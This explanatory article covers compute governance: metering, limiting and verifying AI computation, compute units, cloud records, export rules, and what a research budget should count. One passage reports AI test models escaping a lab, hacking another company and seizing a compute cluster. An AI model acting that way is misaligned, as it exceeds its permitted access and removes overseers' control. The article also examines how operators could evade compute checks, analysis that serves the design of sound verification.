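# Compute governance APIs: metering and limiting the computation of autonomous AI systems

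## What a compute budget interface is

A compute budget interface, or compute governance API, is a set of software or hardware controls that meter an AI system's computation and stop it at an agreed amount. Some versions would also let an outside party check that the system stayed within that amount. As of late 2026, no published standard or product appears to go by either name. Engineers and policy researchers have instead developed separate parts for different purposes: billing records in cloud data centres, spending limits on AI agents, counters inside chips, power meters, and methods for re-running a sample of a company's work to see whether the results match what the company declared.

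These parts differ greatly in maturity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the hardware proposals into 20 mechanisms and rated each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rated the mechanisms that an international treaty would need most among the least mature.

### Terms and a running example

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that a workload executes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Computing capacity is the number of operations that hardware can execute per second. Much of the literature uses "compute" for both, which causes confusion when people write budgets.

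An accelerator is a chip that performs many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre accelerator, can execute about 10^15 per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Training adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) over a large body of data until its outputs improve. Inference is running a trained model on new input, for instance to answer a question. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and the training software shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Producing those attempts is itself inference, so training and inference overlap. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, such as "how much of the budget is left?"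 or "start this job".

A compute budget is a maximum amount of compute for a stated purpose and period. It may also be set in units that stand in for compute, namely chip-hours, joules of energy, or tokens (the word fragments that language models take in and put out). A meter measures use against the budget, and an enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses further work.

A company with 10,000 accelerators at one site might use 1,000 of them for an automated research loop and the other 9,000 to answer customers' requests and do its other work. In the loop, AI agents propose changes to a model, train candidate versions, test them and build the next round on the best. Suppose the loop has 30 days and a budget of 10^24 operations. That is roughly three times what Shavit lists for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about two fifths of what the 1,000 chips could execute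 in 30 days if they were all H100s running at their peak rate.

### Measuring, limiting and verifying

A compute budget interface has up to three functions: measuring, limiting and verifying. Measuring means adding up what the loop has used. Limiting means comparing that total with the budget and refusing the next job when too little remains. Verifying means giving someone who does not trust the company good reason to believe the total. Ansari's taxonomy has nearly the same categories, called monitoring, enforcement and verification. A system can perform one function without the others. For example, an electricity meter measures use without limiting it, and a rule that ends every job after an hour limits work without counting operations.

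The functions can sit in three places. The highest is the agent runtime, the program that passes an agent's requests to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running code or launching an experiment. The runtime can count tokens and block the next step, usually after reserving the most tokens the step could use. Its records also show what each step was for. But it counts only the work that passes through it. If an agent in the research loop launches a training job on 200 chips, the runtime may record one short command, while the job uses a large part of the month's budget.

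The data centre or cloud service is the layer below the runtime, where a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that cloud companies often charge by the chip-hour and so already keep the necessary records. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they leave out chips on a company's own premises, and nobody adds up the use of a customer who spreads work over several providers.

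The lowest place to put a meter is the chip, where it would count operations as they happen, whichever program requested them. H100s already contain performance counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Even better hardware would not show what a computation is for, because a chip receives a stream of very low-level instructions, as Sastry and colleagues note. A multiplication for the research loop looks the same there as one for a customer's question.

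A meter close to the hardware is harder for software to bypass, but its count reveals less about what the computation is for, and a budget for "automated research" depends on knowing that. A working system would probably have to combine records from at least two of the three levels.

### The operator's own limit and the outside check

Two quite different relations can lie behind the same budget. In one, the operator, meaning the company or state that runs the chips, limits its own AI system. In the other, a verifier limits the operator. The verifier is an outside party, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government, that has to check the operator's claims without having to trust it. (Shavit and many later authors call the operator the "prover".)

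An operator limiting its own system wants an accurate count of the compute used. Overspending costs money, and it may mean that an agent has gone beyond its task. The risks come from the AI system and from ordinary mistakes, so the log and the enforcement point must be where the agents cannot change them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, the models also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. An agent that controls a cluster can use compute that no runtime charges to its budget.

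Suppose none of this happens at the example site, and after 30 days the scheduler's log shows that the research loop used 9.6 × 10^23 operations. That is enough for the company's engineers, but a verifier who receives the same file learns only what the company claims. An administrator could have changed the total before sending it, or altered the logging program to record wrong figures. Even if every line of the log is correct, a second research loop could have run on the other 9,000 chips under the label "customer service", or under no label. At the H100's peak rate, those chips could execute another 10^24 operations in about 31 hours.

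A digital signature does not fix this if the operator holds the signing key. The signature proves that the operator issued this exact file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the numbers were right when the operator signed. Depositing each entry with the verifier immediately is somewhat better because it prevents later rewriting, but the entry could already be false when it is deposited.

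Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware write the log, so that inspectors need not trust the operator to do it. The chip would run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and the chipmaker would sign only firmware that keeps the log. The chip would also supply an attestation, a signed statement of what software it ran. Shavit does not expect these protections to stop a determined state, since somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat them. Most such attacks leave physical damage, however, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips.

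The check matters even if the operator is not malicious. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", a party that would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload in GPU-hours (hours of accelerator time), sort the work into categories and publish the shares, which an outside auditor would verify. The risks they list include deception by executives, staff conspiring without the leadership's knowledge, and classifications drifting in a convenient direction without anyone lying. They judge the basic version of the plan not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when the pressure to cheat would be considerable. They believe additional measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even then, though this estimate is based on argument rather than a trial.

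Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations until it was revoked in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements.

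Verification detects forbidden computation but does not stop it. In Shavit's worked example, the verifier aims to detect a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. That may deter an operator who fears being caught, but it does not help an engineer who needs to halt an agent the same day. Shavit notes, however, that a verifier could catch a run before it finishes by setting the alarm at a fraction of the forbidden amount and inspecting chips continuously.

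The outside check, unlike the internal limit, also has to protect the company's secrets. A company can let its own engineers read everything in the log, but it will not give a regulator or a rival state its weights, training data and experimental plans, so Shavit makes confidentiality a requirement of the design. Ideally, a verifier would receive only a total, a category, and some proof that both are right.

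### Where the idea came from

Compute governance, the use of computing power as a tool for AI policy, grew out of the idea of checking AI systems from outside. Sastry and colleagues trace it to work by T. Hwang in 2018, and their own paper gives the fullest explanation of why compute might serve better than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. Four properties of chips follow from this difference or accompany it.

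- Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling.
- It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can cut off anyone else's access.
- It is quantifiable: inspectors can count chips and look up their rated performance.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. When the paper appeared, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made.

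The third property is less useful for a budget than it first seems. Counting chips measures capacity, not how many operations went into a particular purpose. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the two and note that methods for quantifying training compute are not fully standardised. Anyone can establish that the example site holds 10,000 accelerators, but not, from that number alone, how the site divided its work between customers and the research loop.

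Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed human performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10^23 operations of training. The research loop's budget would cover ten such runs. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems over time. The summary also warns that detailed reporting could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. It concludes that such controls should apply only to very large amounts of specialised hardware.

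Much of the later work on verification builds on Shavit's March 2023 proposal, which has three parts. At random moments, a chip's firmware would save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a record of each training run that could account for every snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that inspectors knew which chips existed and could pick a sample. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021, could detect a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world with 90 percent probability. The estimate assumes that the open technical problems Shavit lists can be solved. It also concerns large single training runs, whereas a research loop might divide 10^24 operations among hundreds of small experiments and a lot of inference, with no single run large enough to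 stand out.

### The call for tools to pace AI development

That gap became a practical concern in 2026, as AI companies moved towards automating their own research. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition deters each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, name any specific tool or use the word "compute".

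IFP found the letter's term "pacing" vague and its claims not well enough justified, but considered some preparation worthwhile. Its own version of pacing would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and, once a company crossed one, steer resources towards serving customers or safety work. Any such rule depends on a trustworthy account of how compute is used. This is the central argument of *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), which holds that companies could evade nearly every rule short of switching the chips off by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

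The hardware firm Amodo (*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*) is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, in which a verifier would recompute samples of the work that passed over the network. Amodo stands to gain from demand for such equipment, and one rack holds far fewer than 10,000 accelerators.

Some proposed limits use measures other than compute. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say where the first limit should be set. A perplexity limit applies to the finished model rather than to the compute used to build it, so it avoids the objection that a compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve.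 But a verifier can measure perplexity only for models the operator discloses, and Lifland's point about unmonitored compute seems to apply here too.

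## Measuring compute: units, formulas and cloud records

An operator who wants to know whether the research loop has used its 10^24 operations usually has to estimate the number from something easier to observe, such as how long the chips ran, how large the trained models were, how much electricity the machines drew, or how much the cloud provider charged. These methods rarely give the same answer. Their estimates can differ enough that a good deal of work goes unnoticed, or that the same training run is above a legal threshold by one method and below it by another.

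### Two estimates of the same workload

One estimate starts from the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give it as:

compute = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

The peak rate is the largest number of operations per second that the chip can execute according to its maker. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. In the running example, 1,000 accelerators with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second run at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds:

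10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

At that pace the loop would reach its budget about a day before the month ended.

The other estimate starts from the model. For most language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. The forward pass, which runs the model, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.73 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.73 × 10^12 operations, again about 1.04 × 10^24. Inference uses only the forward pass, so its factor is roughly 2.

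The rule leaves out some operations that become significant when the model processes very long texts. For models that use only part of their weights on any one token, it should count only the weights in use. It also gives the compute for one training run, whereas the research loop consists of many. Training a small candidate model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, so the loop's budget would cover more than 8,000 such runs. Applying the formula to the whole loop would require an accurate record of every run, including the failed ones, and of all the inference in between.

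The two formulas use information from different people. Whoever runs the data centre knows the number of chips and the hours, and can often measure utilisation. Only the developer knows the size of the models and how many tokens went into them. If the two totals agree, that is some evidence that the declared models account for the work the chips did.

Utilisation is the least reliable input to the hardware formula. Common monitoring tools define it as the share of time a chip was doing any work, so a chip can show 100 percent utilisation while executing only 40 percent of the operations it is capable of. An auditor who entered 100 percent in the formula would calculate 2.6 × 10^24 operations for the loop instead of 1.04 × 10^24.

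### Executed and algorithmic operations

Even with perfect inputs, the formulas may give different results because they count different things. The model formula gives algorithmic operations, which are those the mathematics of training requires. A counter in the chip would give executed operations, which are all the operations the hardware performed, including repeated ones.

Developers usually do work twice because they are short of memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit on the chips. Developers can discard them and recompute them when needed. If the software recomputes everything, each token requires a second forward pass, so the factor rises from 6 to 8. A developer who declares a run of 10^25 operations by the model formula may then have executed 1.33 × 10^25. If hardware failures also force the developer to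 repeat an eighth of the run, the chips will have executed 1.5 × 10^25, all of it for the declared model.

A budget therefore has to state which count applies. Executed operations suit an operator watching costs, since the chips are occupied either way. The gap between the counts is a problem for a verifier, because an operator could claim full recomputation while having enough memory to avoid it. The operator could then use a quarter of the operations attributed to the declared run for something else, and the totals would still match.

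The law has not settled which training compute to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad body of data. The EU's AI Act counts more broadly, adding up the compute used in activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

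### Number formats

The amount of work an operation does also depends on its number format. Chips can represent a number with 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and developers increasingly train and run models in them. An H100 executes 8-bit operations at about twice its 16-bit rate. If the research loop moved from 16 to 8 bits and kept its utilisation at 40 percent, the same chips would execute about 2.07 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. At that rate, the loop would exhaust its budget in about two weeks, though it might not make progress twice as fast.

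US export rules deal with this by weighting each operation by its length. Their measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second times 16. Counting in 8-bit operations gives the same result, since the rate doubles and the length halves. A compute budget could also count bit-operations, though none of the legal thresholds on training compute does so. Executive Order 14110 counted integer as well as floating-point operations, because chips can do much of the same work with integers and a rule that counted only floating-point operations would miss it.

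### Chip-hours, tokens, money and joules

Since operations are hard to count directly, most working systems budget in other units. The table converts the example loop into each of these, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and a power draw of 1 kilowatt per chip.

| Unit | Amount for the 30-day loop | Who can read it | What changes its relation to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.04 × 10^24 | The data centre, by estimate or chip counters; the developer, from model size and tokens | Recomputation, number format |
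| Chip-hours | 720,000 | The scheduler, the cloud provider, the paying customer | Utilisation, chip generation |
| Tokens | 1.73 trillion in training, or about 5.2 trillion in inference, with a 100-billion-parameter model | The agent runtime, the developer | Model size, length of the text in view |
| Money | $1.44 million | The cloud provider, the paying customer | Rental prices, discounts |
| Energy | 720 MWh, or 2.6 × 10^12 joules | Whoever has access to the electricity meter | Chip generation, workload, cooling |

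Chip-hours are probably the most practical of these for an outside check, because they require no estimate of utilisation and both parties to a cloud contract already count them. However, a newer chip performs more operations in an hour. The National Law Review article puts Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, at a TPP of about 36,000. At the same utilisation, 720,000 hours on B200s would therefore yield about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. If an operator fixed a budget in chip-hours before such an upgrade, the same budget would allow more than twice as much computation afterwards.

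The obvious remedy is to convert everything into hours on one reference chip, and several organisations have started to do so for commercial reasons. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists at least five units called "standard compute unit" or something similar. In May 2026 the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced futures contracts, pending regulatory approval, whose unit is one hour of 16-bit arithmetic on one H100. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in "degrees" of compute, each equal to one hour at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At peak rates, an H100-hour equals about 3.2 degrees.

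The results of such conversions depend on whether the coefficients come from the data sheet or from the chip's actual behaviour. Li and colleagues, who work for a Shanghai company that is developing its own unit, compared the two for the chips in their system. The values differed by 74 percent for AMD's MI300X and by 31 percent in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. They take this as proof that data sheets are not enough and that meters must correct for overheating, faults and slow connections between chips. That seems right, but they also state that outsiders cannot reproduce their calibrated values from the makers' specifications, so a verifier would have to trust whoever did the calibration.

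Tokens are a convenient unit for the agent runtime, which can count them directly, but the number of operations per token depends on the model. Producing one token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations with a 100-billion-parameter model and a tenth of that with a 10-billion-parameter model. An agent limited to a billion tokens could therefore use ten times as much compute by switching from the smaller model to the larger one. Money partly corrects for this because providers charge more for larger models, so it is a sensible unit for a company controlling its own costs. It suits a regulator poorly, because the same $1.44 million buys twice the compute if rental prices halve, and a company that owns its chips can set any internal price it likes.

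One advantage of measuring energy is that the electricity company may have its own record of how much was used. However, the number of operations per joule varies with the chip and the workload, and a budget in joules must also specify where the energy is metered. At the small Shanghai site that Li and colleagues describe, the servers drew about 54.5 kilowatts, while the supply and distribution equipment had a design capacity of 180 kilowatts. Their published figure for compute delivered per kilowatt-hour is consistent with the design capacity. Using the measured draw instead would roughly triple the figure.

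### What cloud providers already record

When a customer rents chips, the provider's bill is the only record the customer did not write. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments build on it. The paper compares cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which must look out for money laundering. Under its scheme, providers would help secure AI models against theft, keep records of large customers' use, verify some of those customers' claims, and cut off those who break the rules.

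Heim and colleagues judge that the records providers already keep would probably let them estimate how much compute a job consumed and whether it was large-scale training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers could not learn what data went into the training or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. In the example, a provider could likely see that 1,000 chips were being used for training, but not that AI agents had chosen the experiments. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an open problem, since a customer might disguise one type of job as another.

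The records are only useful if the provider knows who the customer is. Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long had to carry out, establish the customer's legal identity, owners and line of business. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and for reports when those customers trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping to domestic customers whose use reached frontier scale.

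Avellar and Grunewald proposed a more specific version for export controls in 2026. A cloud provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records, apply the hardware formula to each customer's jobs, add up the results, and compare them with the accelerator-hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would report each customer's total operations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, or to an accredited auditor. The reports would cover only customers above a certain number of chip-hours per quarter, which Avellar and Grunewald don't specify. They believe such audits could start within about a year. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated actor could get around it.

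A provider that cannot measure utilisation may assume a default value or infer the number of operations from power consumption. The example loop's 720,000 chip-hours correspond to 7.8 × 10^23 operations at 30 percent utilisation and 1.43 × 10^24 at 55 percent, so the choice of default can determine whether the loop appears to be within its budget or well over it. A cautious regulator might assume 100 percent, which gives an upper bound but overstates nearly everyone's use. Reports may also arrive too late to stop a loop, since one that ran for 30 days in January might not appear in a report until July.

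Customers who use several providers are harder to track. Suppose the company rented 250 chips from each of four clouds instead of running 1,000 at its own site. Each provider would record 180,000 chip-hours, and if the reporting threshold were 200,000 per quarter, none would report anything. Even without a threshold, each provider would list the company under a different account number, and perhaps under the name of a different subsidiary. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as American financial institutions do to detect fraud. Someone could then add up the four accounts, provided that ownership checks had linked them to one parent company.

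The slower network between sites makes it somewhat harder to split up a single large training run, but this obstacle is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. The research loop would be even easier to split up, since its small experiments hardly need to communicate with each other.

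None of this helps much when the developer and the provider are the same company. Many of the largest AI developers own their data centres or have exclusive arrangements with the firms that do. Heim and colleagues insist that the computing divisions of such companies should have the same duties as any other provider, even if the companies class their use as internal. But the companies would then be reporting on themselves. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify the documents.

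### Limits on amount and limits on capacity

The units described so far measure the amount of computation done over a period. Many laws and statistics use measures of capacity instead. Given enough time, a company can stay within a capacity limit and still do an enormous amount of computation.

A developer who passes a training compute threshold takes on duties such as reporting and testing, but the threshold does not cap compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has applied since August 2025. The United States no longer has a federal equivalent, because Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes an export control that BIS introduced in January 2025 on the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS never enforced the rule that contained this control, and removed the control in November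 2026. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have defined covered models partly by compute, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

These thresholds apply to individual models, whereas a budget for automated research applies to a whole activity. If it spread the work over enough separate models, the example loop could use 10^24 operations every month for a year, 1.2 × 10^25 in all, without any model reaching the EU's threshold. Better algorithms weaken the thresholds further. The George Washington article cites research in which algorithmic improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. The article recommends using a threshold to select models for closer examination and having a procedure for updating it.

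China's official statistics measure capacity. According to Li and colleagues, the convention adds up the theoretical peak rates of chips in 32-bit arithmetic and reports the total every quarter, with random checks of electricity and network-traffic meters. They associate it with two standards from 2026, GB/T 47514 and YD/T 6693. Nvidia lists the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate as about 67 trillion operations per second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. The example site of 10,000 H100s would therefore count as 0.67 × 10^18 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10 × 10^18 in the 16-bit format AI developers use. Because designers give different amounts of space to 32-bit circuits, each type of chip needs its own conversion factor, and a national total cannot be converted without a list of the chips it includes.

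This kind of statistic is designed for planning power lines and data centres and is useful for that, but it would help little with enforcing a budget. The site's figure is the same whether the research loop is running or idle. A spot check of the electricity meter might show that the machines were on, but not what they were doing.

The United States adopted a binding limit on capacity in November 2026. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply such chips to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's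 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November and that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS did not convert the figure into a number of chips. Dividing it by the H100's TPP gives 758 chips, as the National Law Review article reports, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts it at about 760. This is a small cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of some 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for training advanced models. It is also far smaller than the data centres above 10 megawatts that BIS drew exporters' attention to in May 2025, which would hold about 10,000 chips or more at 1 kilowatt per chip.

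The research loop's 1,000 H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million. A Chinese company renting them in Malaysia would exceed the limit on the first day, when the chips had executed only a fraction of their budget. With 757 chips, the company would stay under the limit indefinitely. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would execute 10^24 operations in about 38 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, nearly the EU's threshold for a single model. The rule requires no metering because the data centre only has to know how many chips its covered customers can access. This makes it much easier to check than a limit on operations, but also much cruder.

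The rule still depends on knowing who the customers are. An exporter must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether any customer has owners in the restricted countries. If the data centre declines to answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt. Splitting work among providers is harder than it would be under a simple limit per site, because BIS counts data centres as linked when they share workloads over a digital connection. But a customer who rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected firms, and used them for separate experiments, would still seem to fall outside the rule. A customer who rented any number of chips inside the United States would also seem to fall outside it, because the rule covers only exports, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

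The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or videos to show. According to ChinaTalk, the exception covers only systems that rank, filter or suggest, not those that generate content, and BIS alone will decide how to interpret and verify that. Counting chips cannot establish whether a customer qualifies. ChinaTalk notes that the operator of the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such a company could plausibly describe much of its computing as recommendation.

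## What a budget covers: training, self-evaluation and ordinary use

The example budget allows 10^24 operations for automated research, so somebody has to decide which operations count as research. The operator trains models, tests them, has them grade each other's work and uses them to answer customers' questions. These tasks often use the same model on the same kind of chip. An operator close to its limit also has a reason to classify ambiguous work as exempt.

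### How self-evaluation feeds training

Self-evaluation is the compute an AI system uses to produce and score its own outputs, its checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) or its candidate successors. Most of it is inference, but the scores affect training. In reinforcement learning, they directly guide changes to the weights. In an automated research loop, they also determine which experiment the agents try next, and no weights need to change at that step.

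Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, documented such a loop in detail. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce a particular fault in a small language model, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, and each round had the same steps:

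1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, chooses a new method and describes it in a short paper.
2. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if, for example, the training data comes from a stronger model or from the benchmarks.
3. The agent's program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an accelerator with roughly the same peak rate as the H100.
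4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not become significantly worse.
5. The score goes on the leaderboard, where all five agents can see it before their next proposal.

A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods. For all ten faults, the top method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

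The training used little of the example budget. At 40 percent utilisation, 150 half-hour sessions come to about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, so the budget would cover about 9,000 runs of that size. Running the agents probably cost more than the training. Chen and colleagues put the cost of using the model at roughly $4 per agent per hour, or $960 for five agents over 48 hours. The 75 chip-hours of training would cost $150 at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Prices are a poor guide to operations, but a meter that recorded only the training could easily miss most of the computation the loop used.

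Strictly speaking, little of this was self-evaluation, because the small models were open models such as Qwen and Llama, not successors to Claude. But the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in another experiment Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 apply the approach to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. If a budget left out stand-in models, an operator could do most of its research on small models without counting it against the budget. The definition therefore has to include any model whose scores guide the design of a successor.

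A budget also has to account for work done long before a training run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with researchers from leading AI companies, which now use models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems. One company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with built-in scoring. Generating these environments doesn't change a model's weights, but they are made only for use in later training.

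### Four boundaries and five hard cases

There are at least four ways to decide what the budget covers. It could cover computation that updates a model's weights, jobs that the operator labels as AI research, everything except work whose output goes to an outside customer, or all computation at the site. The table shows which of five difficult kinds of work each option would cover.

| Hard case | Weight updates | Stated purpose | Recipient of the output | Total compute |
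|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark run on a checkpoint | No | Yes, unless labelled product testing | Yes | Yes |
| Customer outputs later used as training data | Not when produced | Not when produced | No | Yes |
| Safety research that also raises capability | If it trains a model | Depends on who classifies it | Yes | Yes |
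| Many small experiments | If the budget adds up all runs | If every run has a label | Yes | Yes |

The problem with metering only weight updates is clearest in reinforcement learning. By the earlier rule of thumb (2 operations per parameter to generate a token, 6 to train on it), generation accounts for a quarter of the computation if the software trains on every attempt. If it discards nine attempts out of ten, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in updates, and a meter that counted only the updates would miss 77 percent of the computation. Even a meter that could distinguish training from inference by power draw would classify generating the attempts as inference.

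The EU uses a broader version of this boundary. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. Attempts in reinforcement learning would presumably count, but a benchmark run on a checkpoint would not if people only read the score. If an agent uses the score to decide which checkpoint to continue training, the run has influenced the final weights, though perhaps not "directly".

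Classifying compute by its stated purpose comes closest to what the budget is meant to limit, and it suits an operator controlling its own agents. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent must record its motivation, planned change and compute budget before submitting each experiment to the cluster, so the operator has a stated reason on file for every job. The labels are much less useful to an outside verifier, because they come from the party whose work the budget limits.

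Labels are weak even when everyone is honest, as the case of safety research shows. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) describes a loop much like the one at Anthropic, but aimed at ordinary performance rather than safety. In one task, the loop raised a small language model's score on a general benchmark by 38.7 percent. Agents in both loops propose a change, train a model, read the score and try again. An operator could probably turn the safety loop into a capability loop by changing the benchmarks, and improvements to the software would help both.

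The recipient of the output is easier to establish, because a customer has a contract and pays a bill. This boundary puts reinforcement learning, checkpoint tests and safety research inside the budget without requiring interpretation. It fails when the operator saves a customer's conversation and trains on it a month later. The original computation is the same whether or not the conversation is later used for training, and nobody could have known at the time whether to count it as research.

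The customer may also be another AI developer. ChinaTalk reports that some companies reselling Claude access in China sell their users' prompts and the model's outputs as training data. It also cites an IFP estimate that copying from American models in this way is worth about 6.5 months of progress to Chinese companies. The American operator would record all of this as ordinary use.

A cap on total compute avoids the need to classify workloads, but it cannot limit research without limiting other uses too. At 40 percent utilisation, the example site executes about 10^25 operations in 30 days. A cap at that level would let the operator move all 10,000 chips to research, while a cap of 10^24 would idle about nine-tenths of the site, including chips that serve customers.

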